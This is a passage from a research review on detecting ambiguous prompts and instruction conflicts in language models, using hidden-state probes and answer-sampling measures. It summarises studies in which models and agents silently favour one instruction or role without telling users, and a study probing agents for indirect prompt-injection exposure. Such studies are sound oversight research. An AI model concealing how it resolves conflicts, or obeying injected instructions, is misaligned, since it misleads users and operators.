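| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9987 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9891 | 0.9690 | 0.8867 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.9977 | 0.9911 | 0.9553 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.55–0.56 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.9997 | 0.9958 | 0.9780 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.44–0.76 |

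Semantic entropy did little better than guessing, and it does no better outside medicine. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.49 and 0.56 for it on AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached. AU-Probe has the advantage of training on labelled examples, and it needs few of them. Liu and colleagues used 960 prompts for their main results, but a probe trained on only 64 still beat the alternatives.

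An AUROC of 0.9999 suggests an easy test as much as a good detector. The original questions are long clinical descriptions, while the rewritten ones are short and use everyday words, so a probe could score well by detecting length or style instead of ambiguity. Testing on MedExQA doesn't rule this out, because it changes the medical specialty but GPT-4o still makes the questions vague in the same way.

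The speed advantage is better supported. AU-Probe took 12 to 75 milliseconds longer per question than a baseline that only uses the probabilities of the model's answer. That is fast enough for an operator to run a probe on every prompt, including the great majority that need no review.

In the rash case, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.39, so the weighted sum fell from about 1.52 to −0.45. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in this example, had the lowest AUROC on unfamiliar specialties, so it may be a poor choice for messages that differ even more from exam questions.

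### The simulated clarification test

Liu and colleagues tested whether flags lead to better answers by giving each model vague multiple-choice questions and replacing those that AU-Probe flagged with the clear originals. Accuracy rose for all four models on all three test sets, by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points and by 9.48 on average. On MedQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 48.6% to 59.4%. Flagging questions by asking the model how clear they were also helped, but by less in every case.

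The test contained only ambiguous questions, so false alarms could not occur. A system that flagged every prompt would have replaced every ambiguous question with its clear original. Its AUROC would be 0.5, yet it would match or beat AU-Probe on this test as long as the clear originals were easier to answer. Liu and colleagues credit their probe's lead partly to avoiding needless interventions on clear questions, but the test cannot support that explanation because it included no clear questions.

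If 100 of 1,000 questions in ordinary traffic were ambiguous, an average gain of 9.48 points on those 100 would mean about nine more correct answers. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 45 people with clear questions would also have to answer a follow-up question or wait for a reviewer. That could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for questions about vitamins. The test involved no real users or reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often people misunderstand a follow-up question, don't know the answer, or give up.

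### Other kinds of prompt

An early study gave reason to doubt that one probe could cover the many kinds of prompt that a system for human review would receive. *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?* (Park and Kim, 2025) defined ambiguity by disagreement between people. In one of its tasks, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. For example, 100 annotators judged whether a newspaper that publishes one reader's letter a week must receive many letters and choose one. Fifty said yes, 47 said that it was impossible to tell, and 3 said no.

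Park and Kim trained small neural networks, slightly more complex than linear probes, on the final token's hidden state in three older models. At the best layer for each model, accuracy was 77% to 79% on one collection of sentence pairs and 88% to 89% on another, but only about 58% on sentiment in online comments. Networks trained only on sentence pairs did no better than guessing on sentiment. Even combining the two collections of sentence pairs lowered accuracy. On Llama 2 7B, the best accuracy on the second collection fell from 88% to 58%. Park and Kim concluded that ambiguity depends on the task and the subject matter. However, the models were small, and disagreement is a looser label for ambiguity than having two readings with different answers.

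In October 2026, Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on six newer open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. The unclear prompts were maths problems missing a needed quantity and reading questions whose passage did not contain the answer. Probes tested on the dataset they had trained on had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Probes also transferred between similar datasets, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths collections and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two reading collections. In one maths collection, the clear and unclear versions differed by small edits and a vocabulary-based classifier failed, so the probes there responded to more than word choice.

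Transfer between maths and reading varied widely, from 0.17 to 0.94 at one choice of layer, depending on the model, the direction of transfer and the reading collection. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to give the sound prompts higher scores.

A single threshold also worked poorly across datasets. The researchers trained each probe on other datasets, calibrated its scores, and set the threshold at 0.5. For the two models whose flags they analysed in detail, the system flagged between 94% and 99% of the maths problems and none of the questions in one reading dataset, although half of each dataset was answerable. The probe still ranked prompts better than chance within most datasets. An operator could therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt, but that requires labelled examples of each kind and a way to tell the kinds apart.

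A probe for missing information would help reviewers more if it did not respond to questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. The two kinds of question seemed distinct at first, since probes trained on unanswerable questions scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths collections. But when the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that vocabulary could predict, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether the models represent the two kinds of question differently.

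### Larger models

Most of the probe results above come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Using a larger model does not clearly help the method generalize. In Kamiński and colleagues' tests, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model had a higher average AUROC within datasets than a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model (0.976 versus 0.962), but a lower average across datasets (0.757 versus 0.808).

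*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect which kind of ambiguity a question had, as well as whether it was ambiguous. One of its 173 questions about company accounts concerns Meta's operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps division. In two open models with 30 and 35 billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished questions that were unclear about which part of the company they meant from those that were unclear about which accounting measure they meant. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common type.

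If a flag included the type, a reviewer could see what to check, or the prompt could be sent to someone with the right knowledge. But 80% accuracy on two types is a modest start, and the full set of questions includes more types. Wang and colleagues also compared each question with a version that had clarifying context attached. The hidden states for the two versions differed most in the last few layers. They warn that the extra text may explain part of this difference, and that they have not shown that the models use this information when answering.

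The largest model in these studies is Llama-3.3-70B, which Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, examined along with six smaller ones. They began with ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites, and calculated the average difference between the hidden states of N pairs at each layer:

**v** = (1/N) Σᵢ (**h**ᵢ, ambiguous − **h**ᵢ, clear)

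They added **v** to the hidden states or subtracted it, rather than using it as a detector, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "yes" when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. The effect was stronger on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones, but weak overall. Adding **v** could also mislead a model. One described a question about the birth of the "current Dalai Lama" as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though "current" specifies which one.

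Nikas and colleagues then trained models to match their confidence to their accuracy, using a method that favoured changes along the ambiguity directions. On AmbigQA, the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning without these directions lowered it to 0.127, so most of the improvement did not depend on them. The researchers did not test whether the directions could pick out ambiguous prompts for review, and they say that any conclusion that language models cleanly represent ambiguity is preliminary.

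### Missing information in conversations

People often spread a request over several messages, so a detector has to recognise when a conversation contains enough information. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a simulated user revealed one requirement at a time for a maths problem, a short program or a sentence based on data. They labelled each conversation as complete or incomplete after every message.

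Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. It reached 0.77 to 0.85 at the best layer for conversations, but the probes generally classified a conversation as complete one or two messages too early. A system that relied on them would have stopped flagging while the user was still explaining the task.

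Training on conversations raised AUROC to between 0.925 and 0.935. Part of that performance came from message position, because later messages are more likely to complete a request. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same message number, the average AUROC fell to between 0.79 and 0.81. A classifier that counted words in the user's messages scored 0.79. For this task, access to hidden states gave almost no advantage over a method that anyone can apply to a closed model.

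The researchers then used the conversation probes to decide when a model should ask a question. Between 74% and 88% of the probes' flags were right, compared with 54% to 58% of flags at random moments. The probes caught 68% to 90% of the incomplete turns. A simulated user answered each question by revealing another requirement. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
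|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Prompt the model to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Restate all user messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Ask when the probe flags | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Ask whenever the true label is "incomplete" | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |

Asking for clarification when the probe raised a flag clearly helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen, and made no reliable difference to Ministral. Restating the user's messages scored higher for every model and needed no detector. A perfect detector would have added at most 8 percentage points to the probe's results, and for Qwen it would still have done worse than answering normally. One reason is that the models often corrected a premature answer when the missing details arrived later.

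This test is harder than the one on medical questions because the model had to ask a useful question and then work with a partial reply. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap lies mostly in how models use clarifications, and they advise against deploying their system as a safeguard. If prompts were referred to a person, that person would use the clarifications instead, and might do so better than an 8-billion-parameter model. However, neither Kamiński and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a probe with a human reviewer.

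## Detecting instruction conflicts from a model's hidden states

Suppose an operator's system prompt requires replies in English only and a user asks for French only. A detector that reads hidden states could predict that the two instructions conflict, that the model will answer in French, or that a finished French answer breaks the operator's rule. Researchers have trained detectors for all three purposes and tend to call all of them conflict detection, but only the first kind flags the prompt itself. Most published detectors for conflicts between system prompts and user requests predict which instruction the model will follow or check its answer.

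### Three prediction targets

| What the detector predicts | What it learns to tell apart | Earliest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict is present | Conflicting prompts and sound prompts | Before the reply |
| Which side the model will follow | Conflicts that each side wins | Before the reply, for some models |
| The answer broke a rule | Answers that obey the system prompt and answers that don't | After the reply |

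The three predictions can differ for the same prompt. If the model answers the French request in English, it has obeyed the operator, so a detector of broken rules should not flag a violation. But the prompt still contained a conflict, and the user received a reply in the wrong language, perhaps with no explanation.

A detector that predicts which conflicting instruction a model will follow is trained only on prompts that contain a conflict, so its score is meaningless for prompts without one. It becomes useful once another method has found a conflict. An operator could then send human reviewers only the cases in which the detector predicts that the model will override the system prompt.

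### Taking a side without saying so

Hidden states could help a flagging system because models often fail to report conflicts in their replies. He et al. found that models rarely alerted users to contradictory writing requirements, and results are similar for other kinds of conflict.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models system prompts that assigned two opposed roles with equal authority, such as a risk-seeking adviser and a risk-averse one. Each of the eight role pairs had 20 tasks, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income on horse races. The models mentioned no tension between the roles in half of their replies, mentioned one in 43%, and said they could not fully satisfy both in 7%. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, they raised the conflict in 96% of replies.

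In 45% of replies the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but 35% of those still leaned to one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. A user who reads such a reply sees both views and has little reason to suspect that the model favoured one. Another language model scored the replies, so the figures for slight leanings are approximate.

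Agents disclose even less. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied conflicts between a user's remembered preference and a written procedure the agent was supposed to follow. Agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. When they settled the conflict by calling a tool, they wrote no accompanying text in 98.8% of runs. An instruction meant to help the agents resolve conflicts made them mention conflicts less often.

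In *Position, Role or Label?*, between 0.14% and 2.92% of the replies that chose one option also flagged the conflict or hedged about it, depending on the model. These percentages exclude replies that asked a question instead of choosing.

### Detecting that a conflict is present

The strongest results for this target come from research on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled each step of an agent's work by whether the latest tool result contained such an instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They then used linear probes to predict this label from the hidden state just before the model began its next reply.

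The eight open models ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on combinations of task, attack and agent instructions that were all absent from training. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data for each model. Still, they show that such a signal exists even in very large models.

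Injected instructions are an unusual kind of conflict, though, because they come from an outsider and appear where instructions don't belong. A probe might use those clues to detect them without comparing them with the user's request. The clues are missing when a user asks for exactly five sentences and later for at least ten, so the accuracy of probes for injected instructions is weak evidence of how well a probe would detect that kind of contradiction.

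A probe on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did. A hospital that rents a closed model, and so can't read its hidden states, could pass a conversation through a small open model and read that model's hidden states instead. Dong and colleagues suggest this use, but they tested only transcripts from open models.

This approach can also detect conflicts between a document and a model's training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a probe that detects whether a supplied statement agrees with or contradicts the facts the model has learned. The probe's training pairs come from a dataset of facts before and after deliberate edits. The system places markers around contradicting statements so that the model gives them more weight. This resolves the conflict in favour of the document without human review, but the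 same markers could show a reviewer which lines of a new price list contradict the old prices the model learned.

For conflicts that involve images, *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective from effective conflicts. An objective conflict exists in the input, or between the input and the model's training. An effective conflict appears at a particular step of the model's written reasoning. The researchers collected more than 7,500 pieces of reasoning from three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. Every problem contained one conflict, either between an image and a text, between an image and general knowledge, or between a text and general knowledge.

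Their probes classified each token of the reasoning. When the researchers scored whole passages, linear probes detected conflicts between image and text with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The results for individual tokens were much weaker, with the probe missing 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagging 11.3% of the others. The passage scores overstate how well the probes would work in a live system, which would have to find the conflicting passages itself, because a language model had already marked where each one began and ended.

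Since every problem contained a conflict, the study cannot show how often the probe would flag a prompt without one. It does show that the model's hidden states differ between kinds of conflict, which could help in choosing a reviewer. In two of the models, adding up the token predictions correctly identified every conflict between text and general knowledge.

In 10% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning showed no sign of the objective conflict in the input. Even a perfect detector of effective conflicts would not flag these cases for human review, although they are the ones where the user is least likely to notice that the sources disagree.

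### Predicting whether the system prompt or the user wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposed instructions. One pair required a reply in JSON, a structured data format, versus plain English, and another required a reply beginning with "Hello" versus "Greetings". For each pair, a program could check which instruction the reply followed. The researchers put one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them. They also varied the task and the wording, which produced 114,800 prompts per model, including controls.

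When given only one of the two instructions, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the rate at which models followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Llama-3.1-8B followed an instruction 29 percentage points less often when that instruction was in the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message.

Few replies mentioned the conflict between instructions. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it most often of the eight models, in 34.3% of replies, while gpt-oss-20b did so in 0.3%. Yet moving an instruction into the system prompt barely affected whether Gemma-3-27B followed it. One likely reason is that its input format has no separate place for a system prompt.

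The researchers then trained probes to predict the winner from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. They used equal numbers of conflicts won by each side and left out replies with any other outcome. Their best probe used the direction

**θ** = Σ⁻¹(**μ**_system − **μ**_user)

where **μ**_system and **μ**_user are the average hidden states for conflicts won by each side. The matrix Σ records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together within the two groups, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for that variation. The plain difference between the averages gave a balanced accuracy of 0.81, and the corrected version gave 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.

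Guessing is too weak a baseline because some instructions win far more often than others. Suppose a test contains 100 conflicts about JSON, of which the user wins 80, and 100 about the opening word, of which the system prompt wins 80. Each side wins half of the 200 conflicts, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Always predicting "user" for JSON and "system prompt" for the opening word would be right 80% of the time. A probe could match that by recognising the subject of the conflict, without detecting anything about how the model resolves it.

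Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on a description of each prompt: the pair of instructions, the wording style of each, and which one came from the system prompt. This classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80, so the hidden states added 17 percentage points.

The real gain may be smaller. The second classifier adds up a separate contribution from each item in the description, so it cannot represent a model that tends to answer in plain English rather than JSON no matter who asks for which. The instruction such a model follows depends on the combination of the pair and the arrangement. The description also leaves out the task. A classifier that could combine the items and was given the task might close some of the gap.

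On two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes reached 0.95 and 0.93, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 from the description. These scores come from tokens of the reply, so they don't show that a probe could predict the winner before the model started writing. The probes also transferred poorly between categories of conflict. When they were trained on one category and tested on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. Even within a category it averaged only 0.68 and 0.65, which suggests that the much higher overall scores come partly from recognising the type of conflict.

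An accurate probe may also detect a pattern that has little influence on the answer. For four pairs of instructions, the researchers shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along different directions as it wrote. A direction averaged from four probes raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%.

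All 41 conflicts concern features that a program can check, mainly format, wording and style. Human review would be more useful when, for example, a system prompt forbids dosing advice and a nurse urgently needs it. Such a conflict may not contain telltale words like "JSON", and a reply can partly obey both sides. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to conflicts of meaning or safety.

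### Role conflicts and social standing

The source of an instruction can also affect how a model represents a conflict. In *Who is In Charge?* (October 2025), Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 120,000 conflicting prompts. In some, the system prompt conflicted with the user's message. Others placed both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority.

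The probes predicted whether the reply would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or neither, with an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting. The weights of the probe for conflicts between system prompt and user pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the weights of the probes for the three social settings. A probe trained on one kind of conflict would therefore probably not work on the other.

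The AUROC should be interpreted carefully because Zeng pooled three outcomes that were not equally common into a single score, which rewards a probe for learning which outcome is most frequent. If one outcome made up 80% of cases and the others 10% each, a probe that gave every prompt the same three probabilities would already score 0.85. A baseline that uses only a description of the prompt, like the one that scored 0.80 in the later study, would make the result easier to judge.

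Zeng also measured how strongly the words of each instruction pushed the model towards or away from the first token of its reply. In 25.61% of conflicts between system prompt and user, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions. Every prompt in the set contained a conflict, so a system that flagged prompts only for opposing pushes would have missed about three quarters of them. This may be partly because the measure covers only the first token. Instructions to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five could easily lead to the same opening word.

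### Predicting which document wins

When two documents disagree, the model's choice may become readable from its hidden states only as it writes the answer. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, questions with two documents that supported different answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. Of 1,443 audited answers from the Qwen model, 10.9% acknowledged the conflict. When the prompt told the model to report any mismatch, 35.3% of 1,500 answers did so.

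A direction in the Qwen model's hidden states, measured at the tokens that state the answer, showed which document the answer followed with an AUROC of 0.994. It still worked when the researchers swapped the order of the documents. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt, so a system could use it to hold back an answer but not to flag the prompt before the model responds.

Assefa and Cho found a separate signal for whether the answer would mention the conflict. It was readable just before the reply began, with AUROCs of 0.77 for the Qwen model and 0.82 for Gemma. They propose treating an answer as contested when the hidden states clearly favour one document and the text doesn't mention the disagreement.

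That proposal depends on knowing that the documents disagree. On a set of 100 checked questions, the internal signal was stronger for contradictory documents than for agreeing documents or a single document. This is encouraging, but a difference between groups doesn't give an error rate for individual prompts.

### Checking the answer before delivery

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, built a detector called ELCD, which checks whether a finished answer has broken the system prompt's rules. It runs after the model has written the answer and before the user receives it. The detector takes the last layer's hidden states for the answer's tokens and joins two lists of numbers, the final token's state and the average over the whole answer:

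**v** = [**h**_L ; (**h**_s + … + **h**_L) / (L − s + 1)]

Here s and L are the positions of the answer's first and last tokens. The final state reflects how the answer ended, while the average can pick up a violation earlier on. A small neural network converts **v** into two numbers, f₁ and f₂, and then into a single score called energy:

E(**v**) = −ln(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂))

Training pushes energy down for answers that obey the system prompt and up for answers that break it. The detector learns from pairs, each with one obedient answer and one that broke a rule, through a ranking loss:

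loss = max(0, m + E(**v**_obeyed) − E(**v**_broke))

The margin m is 1, so the loss is zero if the rule-breaking answer's energy is at least 1 higher than the obedient answer's. Otherwise the loss equals the shortfall. If the obedient answer has an energy of −2 and the rule-breaking answer has −1.5, the gap is 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. With energies of −4 and 0, there is no loss. An operator has to choose the threshold from labelled examples because energy is not a probability.

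Ma and colleagues reported the false-alarm rate with the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of the answers that broke a rule. The familiar conflicts were of the eight types used in training, such as language, length and JSON. The new ones involved translation, extracting verbs and identifying languages.

| Model | False alarms, familiar conflicts | False alarms, new kinds of conflict |
|---|---|---|
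| Mistral-7B | 2.67% | 16.59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.27% | 10.27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.45% | 12.89% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.70% | 18.10% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.11% | 45.00% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers from Mistral-7B broke a rule, ELCD would catch 95 of them on familiar conflicts and also flag about 24 sound answers, a precision of 80%. On new kinds of conflict, it would flag about 149 sound answers, and precision would fall to 39%. With Phi-3-mini, most of the answers flagged for review would be sound.

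The test on familiar conflicts has a serious weakness. The examples meant to be normal leave the user's instruction blank, while the conflict examples contain instructions from both sides. An answer's hidden states also carry information about the prompt, so ELCD may partly detect the presence of a second instruction rather than a broken rule. One of the eight conflict types is also not a real conflict, because an answer of ten sentences satisfies both "exactly 10 sentences" and "at least five sentences".

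A program produced the training labels by checking the answers. For rules like these, an operator could run the program on every answer. A detector that reads hidden states would be more valuable for rules that no program can check, such as a ban on individual medical advice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not cover complex policies or subjective safety requirements. They list human review as one way to handle a flagged answer, alongside rejecting it, generating a new one or using a stronger checker, but they did not test reviewers.

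### Evidence that some models give no warning

Ruddell (March 2026) reported in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* that two of three small models showed no internal warning before committing to a wrong answer. The target is closest to ELCD's, because the signal is meant to reveal a faulty answer rather than a conflicting prompt, but the warning would come while the model was still writing.

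The classification is based on one arithmetic problem, which asks the model to start with 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. The expected answer is 36. A misleading version also counts reading the problem as a step, which leads to 48. Ruddell tracked a measure of how the hidden states changed from token to token. In Phi-3-mini, the measure rose sharply 57 tokens before the model committed to 48. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it stayed flat, and the model committed at the tenth token. Ruddell also classified Llama-3.2-3B as giving no warning.

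These were single trials. Ruddell repeated the problem 50 times each for Phi-3-mini and a Mistral model, but the Mistral runs used the base model, not the instruction-tuned version classified as silent. A further experiment on another arithmetic problem also used the base model. The paper doesn't give the formula for the measure, though Ruddell offers it on request. Ruddell's company sells assessments based on the method.

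It is also debatable whether 48 is a mistake, because the misleading version defines what counts as a step "for this problem", and 48 is correct under that definition. A model that accepts the definition has no obvious reason to show internal conflict.

Even if the result holds up, a flat line on one measure doesn't mean the hidden states contain no useful information. The other studies trained probes on thousands of labelled examples, while Ruddell looked for a sudden change in a fixed quantity. A trained probe could succeed where this measure fails, although nobody has run both on the same prompts.

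In repeated trials of Phi-3-mini with some randomness in word choice, as is common in ordinary use, the warning appeared in only 17 of 50 runs. The model settled on an answer in 48 runs, 31 of them without a warning first. An operator who tests a detector with randomness switched off should therefore test it again at the settings users will get.

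## Detecting ambiguity and conflict from a model's answers

A hospital that rents a closed model can still send it the same prompt several times and compare the answers. Detectors that work this way assume that the answers will vary if the question is ambiguous but not if it is clear. They have done only modestly well on ambiguous questions, with AUROCs mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. A simpler method is to ask a model whether the prompt has a problem. This works well for conflicting instructions but is usually close to guessing for ambiguity.

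### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the standard measure of disagreement between answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, credit Kuhn and colleagues with proposing it in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues first used it to detect hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements, in a 2024 *Nature* paper, so it was aimed at bad answers rather than ambiguous prompts.

*Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with the question "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?" The question could refer to Simon & Garfunkel's 1966 album *Sounds of Silence* or to "Sound of Silence", the song that the Australian singer Dami Im performed at the 2016 Eurovision Song Contest.

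The system first sends the question to the model ten times, with some randomness in word choice. A second, smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The share of answers in each group serves as its probability p, and the semantic entropy is −Σ p log₂ p over the groups. Ten imaginary answers might come out like this:

| Group | Answers | p | −p log₂ p |
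|---|---|---|---|
| Simon & Garfunkel | "Simon & Garfunkel" (three times), "Simon and Garfunkel", "Paul Simon and Art Garfunkel", "The duo Simon & Garfunkel" | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Dami Im | "Dami Im" (twice), "The Australian singer Dami Im" | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Disturbed | "Disturbed" | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| All | | 1 | 1.295 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. Without the grouping step, the seven wordings would count as seven different answers and the entropy would be 2.65 bits, mostly because of trivial differences. Some versions weight each group by the probabilities the model gave its answers, which requires token probabilities, while counting answers requires only text.

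Further results confirm that semantic entropy is a weak signal of ambiguity. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, Staliūnaitė and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for classifiers trained on hidden states. Counting the groups of answers, or measuring the gap in size between the two largest, did no better than semantic entropy. Results were similar with commercial models. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) measured 0.57 with GPT-4 on AmbigQA and 0.58 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini on AmbiEnt, a test set about whether one sentence follows from another.

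Semantic entropy, like plain entropy, misses a second reading of the prompt if none of the model's answers reflect it. Both measures also rise when the model lacks knowledge. Ten different guesses give a semantic entropy of 3.32 bits, far more than in the song example.

Shi and colleagues tried to separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge by ignoring rare answers. An ambiguous question should produce a few repeated answers, while lack of knowledge should produce many answers that each appear once. In the song example, dropping every answer that appears only once removes Disturbed, and the entropy of the remaining answers is 0.92 bits. The same rule removes all the answers from the model with ten different guesses.

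Their method has the model read a supporting passage and list all plausible answers, several times over. It then calculates the entropy at several cutoffs and passes the results to a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees. The classifier was trained on only six labelled examples, which were reshuffled to make a larger set. With Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, the method classified 62% to 71% of questions correctly on three datasets. When asked for a yes or no instead, the same model classified 47% to 54% correctly.

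### Changing the prompt

Semantic Volume, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, tests for ambiguity by varying the question and doesn't need any answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes 20 expanded or reworded versions of the prompt, and an encoder turns each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the prompt is clear, the 20 lists should be similar.

The method treats each list as an arrow of length 1 and measures the volume that the arrows span:

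score = ln det(VᵀV + εI)

Each column of V is one vector, reduced to ten dimensions, and the small constant ε keeps the determinant above zero. With two vectors, the determinant is about 1 − s², where s is their similarity. It is 0.19 for two versions with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.75 for two with a similarity of 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested Semantic Volume on CLAMBER, a set of about 3,000 queries, half of them ambiguous. It classified 58.0% correctly, compared with 57.3% for the best prompt they tried on ChatGPT. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 69.1%, but a detector that flagged every query in this set would score 66.7%. The accuracy and F1 score together imply that Semantic Volume caught about 94% of the ambiguous queries and also flagged about 78% of the clear ones. At those rates, if one prompt in ten were ambiguous, only about 12% of its flags would be right.

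The same formula works better on answers. Li and colleagues applied it to 20 sampled answers to predict which quiz answers were wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy.

Chen and colleagues argued in October 2026 that having a language model rewrite a question can hide its ambiguity. To rephrase "When did the team win the championship?", a model has to interpret it, and it may settle on one team. The answers to the new version then agree, so the question looks clear. They tested this on AQuA, a set of questions about photographs. Many of the questions don't make clear which object they mean. With model-written paraphrases, measured uncertainty on the ambiguous questions was lower than with no rewording. The paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.708 for small word changes.

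Their own detector rewords the question without interpreting it, using a program that applies up to 11 fixed rules. The program swaps a word for a dictionary synonym ("largest city" becomes "biggest city"), expands "who's" to "who is", adds an opening such as "Quick question", or replaces "who" with "which person". That last replacement may unintentionally narrow the meaning, since "who" in "Who won?" can refer to a team.

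The model answers the original question five times and each changed version once. The system pools these answers and computes a score that roughly counts the groups of agreeing answers, allowing for partial agreement. If the answers agree completely within each group and not at all between groups, the score equals the number of groups, so the song example would score 3.

A second version uses the model's internals to choose which words to change. It measures how strongly the first token of the answer depends on each word of the question, picks the three most influential words and tries up to four synonyms for each. The table shows average AUROC on two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about images, for which the researchers used related models that accept images.

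| Model family | Best alternative | Fixed rules, text access only | Chosen words, with internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.620 |
| Llama (InternVL for images) | 0.588 | 0.621 | 0.629 |
| Gemma | 0.575 | 0.635 | 0.613 |

Each version does better in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Access to internals may help so little because the system uses it only to choose the words, and the score still comes from the answers. On the text questions alone, both versions have lower averages, between 0.57 and 0.62.

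Chen and colleagues also counted errors for Gemma on AQuA, using the fixed rules. The detector caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and flagged 46 of 180 clear ones, for a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. Most flags were right because three quarters of the questions were ambiguous. If only one in ten were ambiguous, precision would be about 23%, even with the best threshold for the test data.

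Of the 164 missed questions, 154 referred to something in the picture without saying which thing. For 69 of those, the model gave at most two different answers across all the versions, so it had often settled on one object. Of the 46 false alarms, 22 were counting questions, which are clear but hard for a model to answer. Small word changes therefore reduce the two problems of semantic entropy but don't remove them.

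In a follow-up experiment, when the answers to the changed questions were unstable, the researchers showed Qwen3-4B those questions with their answers and asked again. On AmbigQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 12% to 27% for ambiguous questions and from 16% to 34% for clear ones. The larger gain on clear questions also suggests that the detector responds to unstable answers, whatever their cause.

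### Writing out the possible readings

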